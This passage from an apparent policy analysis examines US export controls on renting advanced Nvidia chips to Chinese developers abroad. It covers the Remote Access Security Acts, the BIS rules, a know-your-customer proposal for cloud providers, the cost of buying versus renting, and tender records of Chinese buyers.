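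By then a different chip bill had more momentum. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in April. According to a summary by FDD Action (2026), the bill would ban exports of the most capable chips to adversaries, require advance notice to Congress of other licenses, and speed up exports to allies. The summary does not mention rental. In July, Senate negotiators planned to add the act to the defense bill, along with bills on chip security and chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

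Both remote access bills went to the Banking Committee. Its chair, Tim Scott, first signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed, and that the AI OVERWATCH Act now contains language, backed by McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers. If the final wording matches that description, it may not cover their remote use of chips in Virginia.

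As of December 4, the negotiators had not released the text, so it was unclear whether they had taken the House's definition, the Senate's or a new one, or whether BIS would have to act on it. Both Remote Access Security Acts lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If their substance does not become law through the defense bill before then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

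## The case for renting under supervision instead of selling

House members introduced the CLOUD AI Act in July 2023 to ban remote access from China. Three months later, Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, advised against a ban in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim 2023). They argued that renting chips gives the United States a kind of control that selling them cannot.

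An exporter cannot take a chip back once it is in China, or control what its owner does with it. The owner can also combine it with others into a large cluster. A renter gets only processing capacity, which the provider can reduce or switch off. The provider also knows how much each customer uses, because it bills by the hour. A government worried about large training runs could therefore restrict those and leave other uses alone. Egan and Heim expected that under a blanket ban, American cloud companies would lose market share while Chinese companies built their own capacity or rented it elsewhere.

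Egan and Heim wanted a law requiring American cloud companies to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. No such law existed at the time.

### How the supervision would work

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would keep a running total of the most operations each customer could have carried out, by multiplying the hours used by the speed of the chips. It would not need to look at the customer's code or data. They suggested starting with a threshold equal to the operations used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The provider would get warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. By the time a customer reached it, the provider would have to know the customer's owners, directors and general purpose, or cut off access. It would report to the Commerce Department any customer that fit a government list of high-risk profiles.

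A provider could still rent to a customer it had reported. Egan and Heim wanted to require a license only for organizations on the Entity List that rented above the threshold. For other Chinese customers, they wanted the government to first learn what the customers were doing, then add restrictions if it found a danger. The Hangzhou company isn't on the Entity List, so it could have rented any amount without a license.

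The Hangzhou company might not even have had to identify itself under Egan and Heim's threshold. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. At late-November 2026 prices, renting 1,000 H100s for three months cost about $6.5 million. The comparison is rough because chips have become faster since GPT-4, but the company's rental is probably well below their threshold. It is above the threshold in the November 2026 rule, which doesn't depend on how long a customer keeps its chips. A customer that rented 700 H100s for years would stay below the November threshold but eventually cross Egan and Heim's.

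### Sale and rental compared

| | Selling chips to a company in China | Renting chips to it from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Taking access back | The seller can only refuse later orders and support | The owner can end access the same day |
| What the supplier sees | Little after delivery | Chip-hours, type of chip and network layout, but rarely the job itself |
| Who earns the revenue | The chip maker, once, and the US government through a tariff | The chip owner, for as long as the rental lasts; the chip maker earns from its sale to the owner |
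| Spread to military users | The buyer can resell the chips or let others use them | The customer cannot hand over the chips, but it can share its access or its finished model |
| Lasting stock in China | Grows with each delivery | No chips, but finished models remain |
| Restoring access | Months of licensing, testing and shipping | Hours if the chips are idle, longer if the owner has rented them to someone else |

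The rental revenue goes to American companies only if they own the chips. Egan and Heim largely assumed they would, since most big cloud companies were American. When a Singaporean company owns the chips, Nvidia still makes its sale, but the rent goes to the Singaporean company.

A purchase by Northwestern Polytechnical University, a Chinese university on the Entity List, suggests how sold chips might spread. In October 2026 it named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The notice did not confirm delivery or show where the cards came from, and two chips cannot train a large model. Still, the university would not have needed to deal with an American company to get them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, warns that Chinese resellers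 could also pass chips on to Russia and Iran. A customer renting a server in Malaysia could not pass on its chips without the owner's help.

### Ten thousand H200s, bought or rented

Suppose a Chinese company wants 10,000 H200s. At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $920,000, for a server with eight of them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At that price, the 1,250 servers the company needs would cost about $1.15 billion. The server price is from the unofficial market and is roughly three times that of a year earlier. A buyer with a license presumably pays less.

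To rent the chips, it would pay by the hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $6.88 per H200 per hour on November 28. For a year, that comes to

10,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $6.88 ≈ $603 million.

The price had risen by nearly 15 percent in a week. In early September the trading platform Ornn had put it at $4.56 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*), and at that price a year would cost about $400 million. A customer this large would normally negotiate its own contract, so both figures are only a guide.

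Buying costs as much as two or three years' rent, and the buyer still has to pay for a building, electricity and staff. But at the server price of a year earlier, the same chips would have cost less than one year's rent. Which option is cheaper depends mostly on how scarce the chips are in China.

Renting is easier to reverse than selling. Suppose the US government allows both, then stops them after six months. The buyer still has 10,000 working chips in China. It may have trouble getting repairs and cannot add more chips, but it can keep training new models or lend the chips to a military laboratory. The tenant has only the models it finished in those six months and a saved copy of any it was still training, which it needs other chips to continue.

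AI chips also stay useful for a long time. Nvidia released the H100 in September 2022, and its rental price reportedly rose by 22 percent in the month to early September 2026. If the H200s last four years, the buyer gets about 350 million chip-hours from them. The tenant that loses access after six months gets 44 million, an eighth as much.

### Washington reopens sales

The US government loosened its controls on sales first. President Trump said in late 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. BIS announced the rule governing those sales on January 13, 2026, the day after the House passed the Remote Access Security Act. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips, including the H200, that have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed.

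BIS also capped shipments of each chip model to China at 50 percent of the number American customers have received. Egan and James Sanders, in an analysis for the think tank CNAS (2026), use an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s in total. If 85 percent of those went to American customers, the cap is 850,000 chips. The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment. The chips come from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before going to China, and the US government collects a 25 percent tariff when they enter.

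Several of the other conditions resemble the supervision that Egan and Heim had proposed for rentals. The buyer's customer checks must keep military users and listed organizations from getting remote access. If the buyer rents the chips out, the exporter must verify that model weights trained on them will not go to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. But in Egan and Heim's scheme, an American provider that could switch the chips off would do the checking. The January rule leaves the checking to a Chinese data center, and the American exporter passes on what the data center reports. If BIS finds a violation, it can refuse the next license but cannot disconnect the chips.

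Supporters of supervision would probably have dropped the presumption of denial for Chinese subsidiaries abroad, because American officials have a better chance of inspecting a data center in Kuala Lumpur than one in Shenzhen.

### How many chips arrived

The United States approved far more chips than China received. Records released by a House committee show licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked as approved but not shipped (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's licensed allowance,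 thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology and had not approved large-scale imports. By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, AsiaOne reports, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that about 40,000 had entered the mainland in total.

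Nvidia's sales figures are hard to reconcile with the larger number, 600,000 chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, and has since stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If that revenue had come from 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000. The previous year's server price implies about $38,000 a chip, and at that price $2.4 billion buys only about 63,000. Kessler had seen almost no deliveries by mid-July, so either the Hong Kong stockpile is smaller than reported or many of its chips did not come through licensed sales in that quarter.

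The sales policy has therefore left far fewer chips in China than its critics feared. That is mostly because of Beijing, though, which could release the Hong Kong chips without Washington's approval. Sales are also slow to restart. About eight months passed between Trump's decision and the first deliveries.

### What each side made of it

For most of 2026, a Chinese company needed a license to buy an H200 but could rent the more powerful Blackwell chips abroad without one. People who wanted remote access to be licensed like exports objected to both the H200 sales and the unlicensed rentals. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) said that reopening sales while Congress considered limits on remote access sent mixed signals about what the United States wanted. It called remote access an easy way around the export controls and predicted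 that the H200 sales would help China build better models.

Republican critics in the House focused on the sales. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the chips "the cutting edge of warfare" and described Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies, according to Introl's *The H200 Paradox*. His committee approved its version of the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 a week after the H200 rule. BIS defended the rule as a way to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

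By Egan and Heim's reasoning, Washington had loosened controls on the wrong transaction, because it was now approving sales, which it could not reverse. But the rentals didn't follow their recommendation either, because the companies renting out the chips had no general duty to identify or report large customers. The government therefore got little of the information that was supposed to make renting safer than selling.

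### What the provider cannot see

A provider can measure how much computing a customer does much more easily than it can determine what the computing is for. A customer can claim to be serving users while training a model on the same chips. Egan and Heim admit that providers would find such claims hard to verify, partly because of confidential computing.

One proposal is to look at how the chips are connected, since training needs fast links between many chips and the customer has to specify these links when ordering. This can help identify a large training run, but it can't show whether the model is for writing advertisements or planning air strikes, and a general model can do both. So a usage threshold is useful for limiting the size of Chinese models, but much less useful for blocking only military uses.

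A threshold also gives customers a reason to split their work among several providers or shell companies. Egan and Heim would let providers share information to catch this, although antitrust law might restrict such sharing. Large runs are harder to split because developers prefer a single closely connected cluster.

### The model outlasts the lease

A tenant keeps the models it has downloaded, so a company that expects to lose access can train its models first and then run them for its users on chips in China. Chinese officials wanted companies to do something similar, according to a July report cited by AsiaOne, by using their limited H200s for training and Chinese chips for running the finished models.

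A reporting duty helps only if the government acts before the training run ends. A warning at 50 percent of the threshold might give officials weeks to decide, but they would also need staff who can interpret the report and the power to order a halt. BIS could also put conditions on the finished weights, as it did in January, but it would have to trace every copy.

### Who the landlord is

The comparison also assumes that the landlord would be willing to switch the chips off. Grunewald notes reports that Alibaba lent money to Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented it Nvidia chips, and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. A landlord in debt to its tenant has good reason to keep the chips running and report as little as possible.

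The United States could let only approved providers rent to large Chinese customers. BIS already has a similar approval system for the laboratories that test H200s. They must have their headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal, and BIS can withdraw its approval at any time. Under similar rules for cloud companies, Amazon or Microsoft would probably qualify, but Megaspeed probably would not. The United States could enforce the rules abroad by denying new chips to providers that break them, which Egan and Heim also mention as a last resort. Those providers would still keep the chips they already had.

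### Compared with refusing both

Egan and Heim mostly compare renting with selling, and renting does give the United States much more control. But supporters of licensing would usually rather refuse both. Compared with refusing both, supervised rental still gives Chinese developers computing power, so it is worth offering only if they would otherwise get similar capacity elsewhere, or if what the government learns from supervising them justifies the help they get.

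Recent prices suggest that Chinese developers cannot easily replace rented chips. The price of an H200 server in China tripled in a year, which would be unlikely if domestic chips were a good substitute. After the November rule, EconoTimes reported that the gap between major releases from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI could grow from six months to a year or more. If so, ending rentals hurts Chinese developers, as Egan and Heim said it could. But a supporter of licensing can cite the same delay as a reason never to have rented them the chips.

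## The case for leaving rental open

Requiring licenses for rentals could slow Chinese developers for a few years and still be a mistake if it leads them to build on Chinese chips permanently. Nvidia makes a similar argument. Malaysia has a different complaint, since investors spent billions there while the practice was lawful. Some researchers think that limits on hardware cannot work at all. Some of these arguments conflict. For example, if Chinese developers can easily manage without American chips, renting those chips does not keep them very dependent on the United States.

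### Keeping developers on American technology

Nvidia's argument depends heavily on software. Developers program its chips through CUDA, its software platform, and a team that has tuned its code for CUDA has to rework much of it for Huawei's Ascend chips. As long as the Hangzhou company rents H100s in Malaysia, its engineers keep writing for CUDA. If they can get only Ascend chips, they will learn Huawei's software instead, report its faults and write the tools it lacks. Other companies can then use those tools, which makes it easier for them to switch too.

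The effect could spread beyond China, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to run. In spring 2026 Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model optimized for Huawei's chips, according to notes on the interview in *YouTube Research* (2026). A company in Brazil that wanted to run such a model would also have a reason to buy Huawei's chips.

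Huang was more cautious when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. He had resigned as chief executive earlier that autumn but had since returned to the job. The committee's chair, Tim Scott, opened by calling it "unacceptable" that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology, but he did not apply this principle to rental. He wrote that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply.

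BIS shares this general goal. In its press release on the November rule, BIS committed the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". The disagreement is over whether training a large Chinese model is one of those purposes.

Nvidia also has a financial interest in leaving rental open. It reported $12.4 billion of revenue from China in the six months through July 2026, about 7 percent of its total (Parekh, 2026). Parekh's *AI: Threading the US/China Needle* also cites an estimate by Culper Research, which was betting that Nvidia's share price would fall. Culper estimated that Chinese demand, including demand from customers outside China, drove more than 20 percent of the previous fiscal year's revenue. Even so, Nvidia had asked its cloud partners outside China to limit rental by keeping Chinese customers below a share that ranged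 from 30 to 49 percent.

Losing Chinese tenants would hurt Nvidia less while chips are scarce, because other customers want the chips. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Huang why Nvidia had sold chips to Megaspeed when American companies were asking for more. Huang answered that America is a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). That is a reason to have foreign customers in general, but not a reason for those customers to rent the chips to Chinese developers.

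It is also unclear what the United States would gain from the dependence. If the aim is leverage, Washington has to be willing to cut Chinese developers off at some point, and once it does, they have a strong reason to switch. If the aim is for American companies to set the technical standards, the dependence is useful even if nobody exploits it, but Chinese developers then get computing power for as long as the policy lasts. Supporters of licensing would say keeping them on CUDA is not worth giving them that computing power.

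### Could Huawei replace the rented chips?

A related argument is that customers who can no longer rent Nvidia's chips will fund Huawei's growth. Huang has long made a similar argument about chip sales. In May 2025 he told investors that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition only strengthens them abroad. Decoding Fox News's edit of the third hour of the hearing shows Senator Ruben Gallego reading that remark back to him.

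This can happen soon only if Huawei has chips to sell. Feith (2026), who favors the controls, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Feith also cited an IFP estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. IFP put American production at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents (the B300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips).

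Huawei's output would then be 69,000 to 138,000 B300-equivalents. If one B300 does the work of 2.5 to 4 H100s, depending on numerical precision, Huawei's production for the year would be roughly 170,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents. IAPS put China's rented capacity at 670,000, so replacing it would take Huawei's entire output at its 2026 rate for between about 15 months and four years, leaving nothing for its existing customers during that time.

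This comparison is rough because the rental figure comes from press reports, Huawei's output may grow quickly, and other Chinese companies also make AI chips. But the gap is large enough that Huawei could not fill it within a few months. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, so a developer that loses its rented chips will compete with many others for Huawei's chips.

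Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that China can make up for the gap in performance by linking larger numbers of less advanced chips, because it has empty data centers and abundant energy. Linking chips helps compensate for the weakness of each one, but it does not add to total computing capacity, which IFP's estimate already counts.

Huawei has made more progress with software. DeepSeek has published code for running its models on Huawei's Ascend chips, which makes it easier for others to do the same. This is close to what Huang feared. But running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so the code does not show that Huawei can replace the chips that Chinese developers rent for training.

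Open rental did not stop Huawei from growing. DeepSeek was already supporting Huawei's Ascend chips before the November rule took effect, while rental was still open. In May 2026, Huang said that Huawei had had a record year, was "flourishing in our absence" and was exporting its technology, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. He meant Nvidia's absence from the market inside China, but Chinese companies could rent its chips abroad throughout that record year.

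Rental may even have helped Huawei. The Chinese government held back imports of H200s to favor domestic chips, a policy that would have hurt its AI companies much more if they had not been able to rent abroad. Parekh writes that Beijing wanted computing power for its developers while Huawei and others built alternatives, and got it mostly through data centers in places like Malaysia. If so, open rental let Beijing reserve much of the home market for Huawei without depriving its best AI companies of chips.

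The displacement argument is more plausible over several years. Companies that expect never to rent Nvidia's chips again will sign long contracts with Huawei, which can use the money to expand, and their engineers will improve Huawei's software. But Huawei's growth also depends on the factories and equipment available to it, and on how hard Beijing pushes companies to buy its chips. The evidence from 2026 suggests that American rental policy is not the main influence.

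### Developers who adapt

A broader objection is that hardware controls fail because developers learn to do more with worse chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues this using the example of Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it trained the model on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could then legally sell to China. The model still matched or beat leading open models on several tests.

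Gupta and colleagues examined the published training code to see how Tencent had done it. Hunyuan-Large is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token and so needs less computing. Tencent trained it largely with 16-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than 32-bit ones, and used Microsoft's DeepSpeed software to spread the model across many chips. Memory often limits the training of large models, and the H20 also has more of it than a standard H100, with 96 gigabytes compared with 80.

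The case supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's subtitle, *The Futility of Hardware-Centric Export Controls*. It shows that Tencent could manage with a weaker Nvidia chip, which is much easier than managing without Nvidia chips. Gupta and colleagues describe the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, but the gap is much wider in TPP, the measure that BIS uses. To escape the strictest controls, the H20 had to have less than a third of the H100's TPP. That makes Tencent's achievement more impressive, but the H20 is still an American chip that runs CUDA.

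Efficient methods also help everyone who has chips. If a new technique halves the computing needed to train a model, a company with ten times as many chips can still train ten times as many models, or a much larger one. A control can therefore hold Chinese developers behind American ones even as their models improve. It fails only if it was meant to keep them below a fixed level of ability, because better software will eventually let them reach that level with the chips they have.

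Tencent's later conduct is the best evidence of how far software can make up for weaker chips. The company reportedly used Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud provider, which it would hardly have needed to do if software had closed the gap.

Gupta and colleagues expected Huawei's biggest hurdle to be software that makes proper use of its hardware. DeepSeek's published code suggests that Chinese developers are overcoming it, at least for running models, while the number of chips remains a severe limit.

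### Investments made under the old rules

Malaysia's case for leaving rental open is about investment and has little to do with who wins in AI. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, it approved data center and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit, more than a third of all approved investment, as Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. For nearly all of that time, American rules allowed the chips in those data centers to be rented to Chinese customers.

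Data center owners cannot move their buildings, power connections or cooling systems when the rules change. BIS's rule took effect within days of its release, and lenders and server makers have pulled back. Under the rule, a Malaysian company now needs a license to receive advanced chips, but an American company with a data center next door can use the exclusion Morrison Foerster describes if the supplier reports the transaction.

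Investors did have some warning. BIS had asked for comments on restricting cloud access in October 2023, and the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. But between those dates the Trump administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which investors could reasonably take as a sign that the market would stay open. Some of the threatened capacity was also speculative. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators might sign contracts for large amounts of electricity before they had customers, to lock in the price, and intend half of it for Chinese clients.

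Fairness to these investors is a good argument for a transition period or for letting existing contracts run out, but it doesn't justify allowing rentals to Chinese developers indefinitely. Any change in export controls will disappoint someone who invested under the old rules.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that data center operators should comply with the rule, AsiaOne reports. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they apply to services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The answer could determine whether an operator whose customers resell computing power needs a license.

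Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer line on December 1, telling parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not conditions that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was mostly talking about where companies may export chips they make in Malaysia. The November rule covers chips arriving in data centers there, so his refusal does not directly conflict with it, but it suggests that Malaysia will resist if Washington asks it to exclude Chinese companies altogether.

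### Beijing's objection

China's government objects to the rule as interference in its companies' business with other countries. On November 17, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction means applying a country's law outside its territory. The Commerce Ministry said the same day that the rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

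In June the ministry made a similar complaint about earlier moves to close "loopholes" in the chip controls, but Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) records no threat of countermeasures. The stronger response this time suggests that Beijing expects losing rented chips to hurt. That fits poorly with the idea that the rule benefits Huawei, although governments also protest against measures they expect to withstand.

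### Some restrictions, but not these

The research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks the production of AI chips, supports some controls on China but criticizes the Remote Access Security Act as badly designed. The firm's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel et al., 2026), published four days before BIS filed its rule, lists what the United States gained when Chinese developers used chips outside China. Several of these benefits, such as the power to cut developers off almost instantly, are also part of the case for supervised rental.

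Their other points are about the ties between the two countries' industries. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Dell depend on Chinese suppliers, which makes Beijing's threat of countermeasures more credible. Nvidia and AMD employ engineers in China who write software for their chips, and American startups build on Chinese open models. Chinese developers also publish tools such as DeepEP and DeepGEMM, which help chips work together and do arithmetic faster. If these developers lose their Nvidia chips, they will have less reason to write tools for those chips.

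Patel and colleagues make only a modest claim about displacement, though. They say rental makes China "(even slightly) less motivated" to use its own chips. They also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up inside China, where the US government can't switch them off, which weakens one of the benefits they list.

Patel and colleagues would prefer something like the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, or rules in the style of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. Equipment controls limit how many chips Huawei can make, so they address its growth much more directly than rental policy does. The Diffusion Rule is a stranger choice for critics of limits on rental, because it also covered remote access. Their disagreement with supporters of licensing is therefore mainly about how much rental to allow, rather than whether Washington should regulate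 it.

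## What is documented about Chinese customers of American cloud companies

How much rental Washington should allow depends partly on how much restricted computing power Chinese organizations have obtained from American cloud companies, but the best evidence is about very small purchases. Procurement records show that a Chinese university paid about $28,000 for time on Nvidia chips through Amazon. Accounts of a much larger deal, Oracle's $7 billion lease to Tencent, come mainly from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times.

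### Eleven buyers in Chinese tender documents

In August 2024, Reuters journalists reviewed more than 50 tender documents that Chinese organizations had posted on public databases over the previous year. At least 11 state-linked organizations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, according to *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. The table is based on the buyer-by-buyer list Reuters published with the story. The A100 is the restricted chip that Nvidia sold before the H100.

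| Buyer | What it sought | Cloud provider | Price (yuan) | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Servers with A100s and H100s | Amazon | 200,000 | March 2024 | Bought through a reseller |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | Account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s | Amazon | 85,000 | August 2023 | Bought through a reseller; Amazon denies restricted chips were involved |
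| Zhejiang Lab | Computing for its own language model | Amazon | 184,000 | April 2024 | Says it did not buy |
| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA | Anthropic's Claude 3 model | Amazon | 600,000 | April 2024 | Bought an overseas account |
| Sichuan University | 40 million tokens from OpenAI models | Microsoft | Unknown | April 2024 | Bought through a reseller |
| Chongqing Changan Automobile | Accounts for OpenAI models | Microsoft | Unknown | May 2023 | Unknown |
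| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Suzhou institute | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Unknown | Unknown | March 2024 | A Hefei computing center filled the order |
| Southern University of Science and Technology | One server with eight A100s for four months | Unknown | 196,000 | April 2024 | Bought through a reseller |
| Tsinghua University | At least 10 servers with eight A100s each | Unknown | Nearly 500,000 | November 2023 | Contract awarded |
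| China Coal Research Institute | Four servers with A100s | Unknown | Unknown | June 2024 | Unknown |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure | Three-year account with access to A100s | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Contract awarded |

Six of the eleven buyers named an American cloud company, but only Shenzhen University clearly bought time on restricted chips from one. Amazon said that nearly all of the Fujian college's purchase was for skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips.

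The prices also suggest that the Fujian purchase was tiny. Southern University of Science and Technology paid about 8.4 yuan ($1.17) per hour for one A100. At that price, the Fujian college's 85,000 yuan would rent 4,000 chips for about two and a half hours. That is too short to be useful, so the figure of 4,000 must describe the size of Amazon's clusters.

Shenzhen University's 200,000 yuan would rent one server with eight A100s for about four months at the same price. That is about 1 percent of the chip-hours that the invented Hangzhou company rents, and its chips are the faster H100s.

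The four tenders naming Amazon add up to 1,069,000 yuan, or about $150,000. Shenzhen University's chips account for 19 percent of that, or 27 percent if the Fujian purchase is counted too. More than half the money was for Claude 3, a finished model rather than chips for training one. The two tenders naming Microsoft were also for finished models.

The other five tenders do not show that an American company rented out anything. Nvidia sold A100s freely in China until October 2022, so a Chinese supplier could have filled those orders with chips already in the country. USTC's order, for 4,000 A100s, is by far the largest in the table. Renting that many at the price above would cost about $3.4 million a month. Each A100 has a TPP of 4,992, based on the processing speed Gupta and colleagues give, so the order totals about 20 million. That is above the 12 million threshold in the November 2026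 rule. No other order that states a number of chips comes close to the threshold.

USTC is also the only buyer that Reuters identifies as on the Entity List. BIS added it in May 2024 for acquiring American quantum computing technology that could help China's military and for its involvement in the country's nuclear program. USTC had already published its tender and found a supplier by then, and nobody has identified the cloud provider, so the case does not show an American cloud company serving a listed organization.

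Gupta and colleagues cite a clearer case of companies under US sanctions renting chips, though it doesn't involve an American cloud company. The Financial Times reported that iFlytek and SenseTime used A100s through a cloud company called AI-Galaxy.

Amazon told Reuters that it complies with all applicable US laws, and the rentals were lawful at the time. Microsoft did not respond. Two former Amazon executives said the company had sales teams dedicated to Chinese clients, in China and abroad. After Reuters contacted it, Amazon added notes to dozens of Chinese-language posts explaining that some services were not available in its China regions, and removed several promotional posts.

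The small sums are a poor guide to the total, because private companies such as ByteDance do not normally publish tenders. The documents are good evidence that state-linked organizations could get access to Amazon's cloud services through Chinese resellers, but not of how much computing power China's largest AI developers rented.

### What Microsoft and Google offered

In 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and Google were offering to rent Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, including AI startups, in data centers outside China. Employees familiar with Microsoft's service said its servers had A100s and H100s, according to Heise's *Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips from Google and Microsoft*. One source said Google was confident its service complied with export controls. The companies did not immediately respond to questions, according to Reuters' *Google, Microsoft offer Nvidia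 chips to Chinese companies, the Information reports*.

Microsoft's employees are well placed to know what it sells, so their account is good evidence that a Chinese startup could rent H100s there, but it does not show how many did. The Information also described many smaller cloud companies in the United States, Europe and Asia whose Nvidia servers were available to Chinese customers, so a company that Microsoft turned away could have asked one of them.

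### Oracle's lease to Tencent

The largest reported deal is Tencent's lease of about 100,000 advanced AI chips from Oracle, which the Financial Times reported on September 30, 2026. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from Oracle to accelerate AI push*, 2026). According to *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026), the chips were in several Oracle data centers in Southeast Asia, and the five-year lease was worth about $7 billion, with about 30 percent due upfront. Neither company has confirmed the deal or disclosed the type of chip, and Oracle rents out both Nvidia and AMD chips (Patrizio, *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*, 2026).

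The reported terms imply a price of

$7 billion ÷ (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.60 per chip-hour.

That is 43 percent below the standard rate for an H100, according to *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026). A customer that commits to five years and pays $2.1 billion in advance can expect a large discount, so we can't tell from the price which chip is being rented. But the low price makes Nvidia's newest chips seem less likely, because they normally rent for more than the H100.

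If the chips were H100s, the lease would equal about 15 percent of the 670,000 H100-equivalents that IAPS uses as its figure for China's rented capacity, and about 130 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. One contract this size would matter far more than all the purchases in the tender documents.

Tencent's public statements support part of the story, because they confirm that it was paying someone in advance for computing power. Its chief financial officer, John Lo, blamed those payments and spending on AI infrastructure for the company's negative cash flow of $2.06 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That amount is close to the reported upfront payment to Oracle, but the match is probably a coincidence, since cash flow is what remains after all of Tencent's income and spending. Dina also reports that Tencent's executives planned to use the capacity first to train larger versions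 of its Hunyuan models and then to run them. Tencent's own cloud business might later rent it out.

Tencent's technical publications are weaker evidence of renting. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent had openly described using A100s for experiments on HunyuanDiT, an image-generating model it released in 2024, but it could have bought those chips before the controls. They also concluded from the network settings in Tencent's published training code that the company was probably using chips in its own data centers, because cloud customers can rarely adjust such settings.

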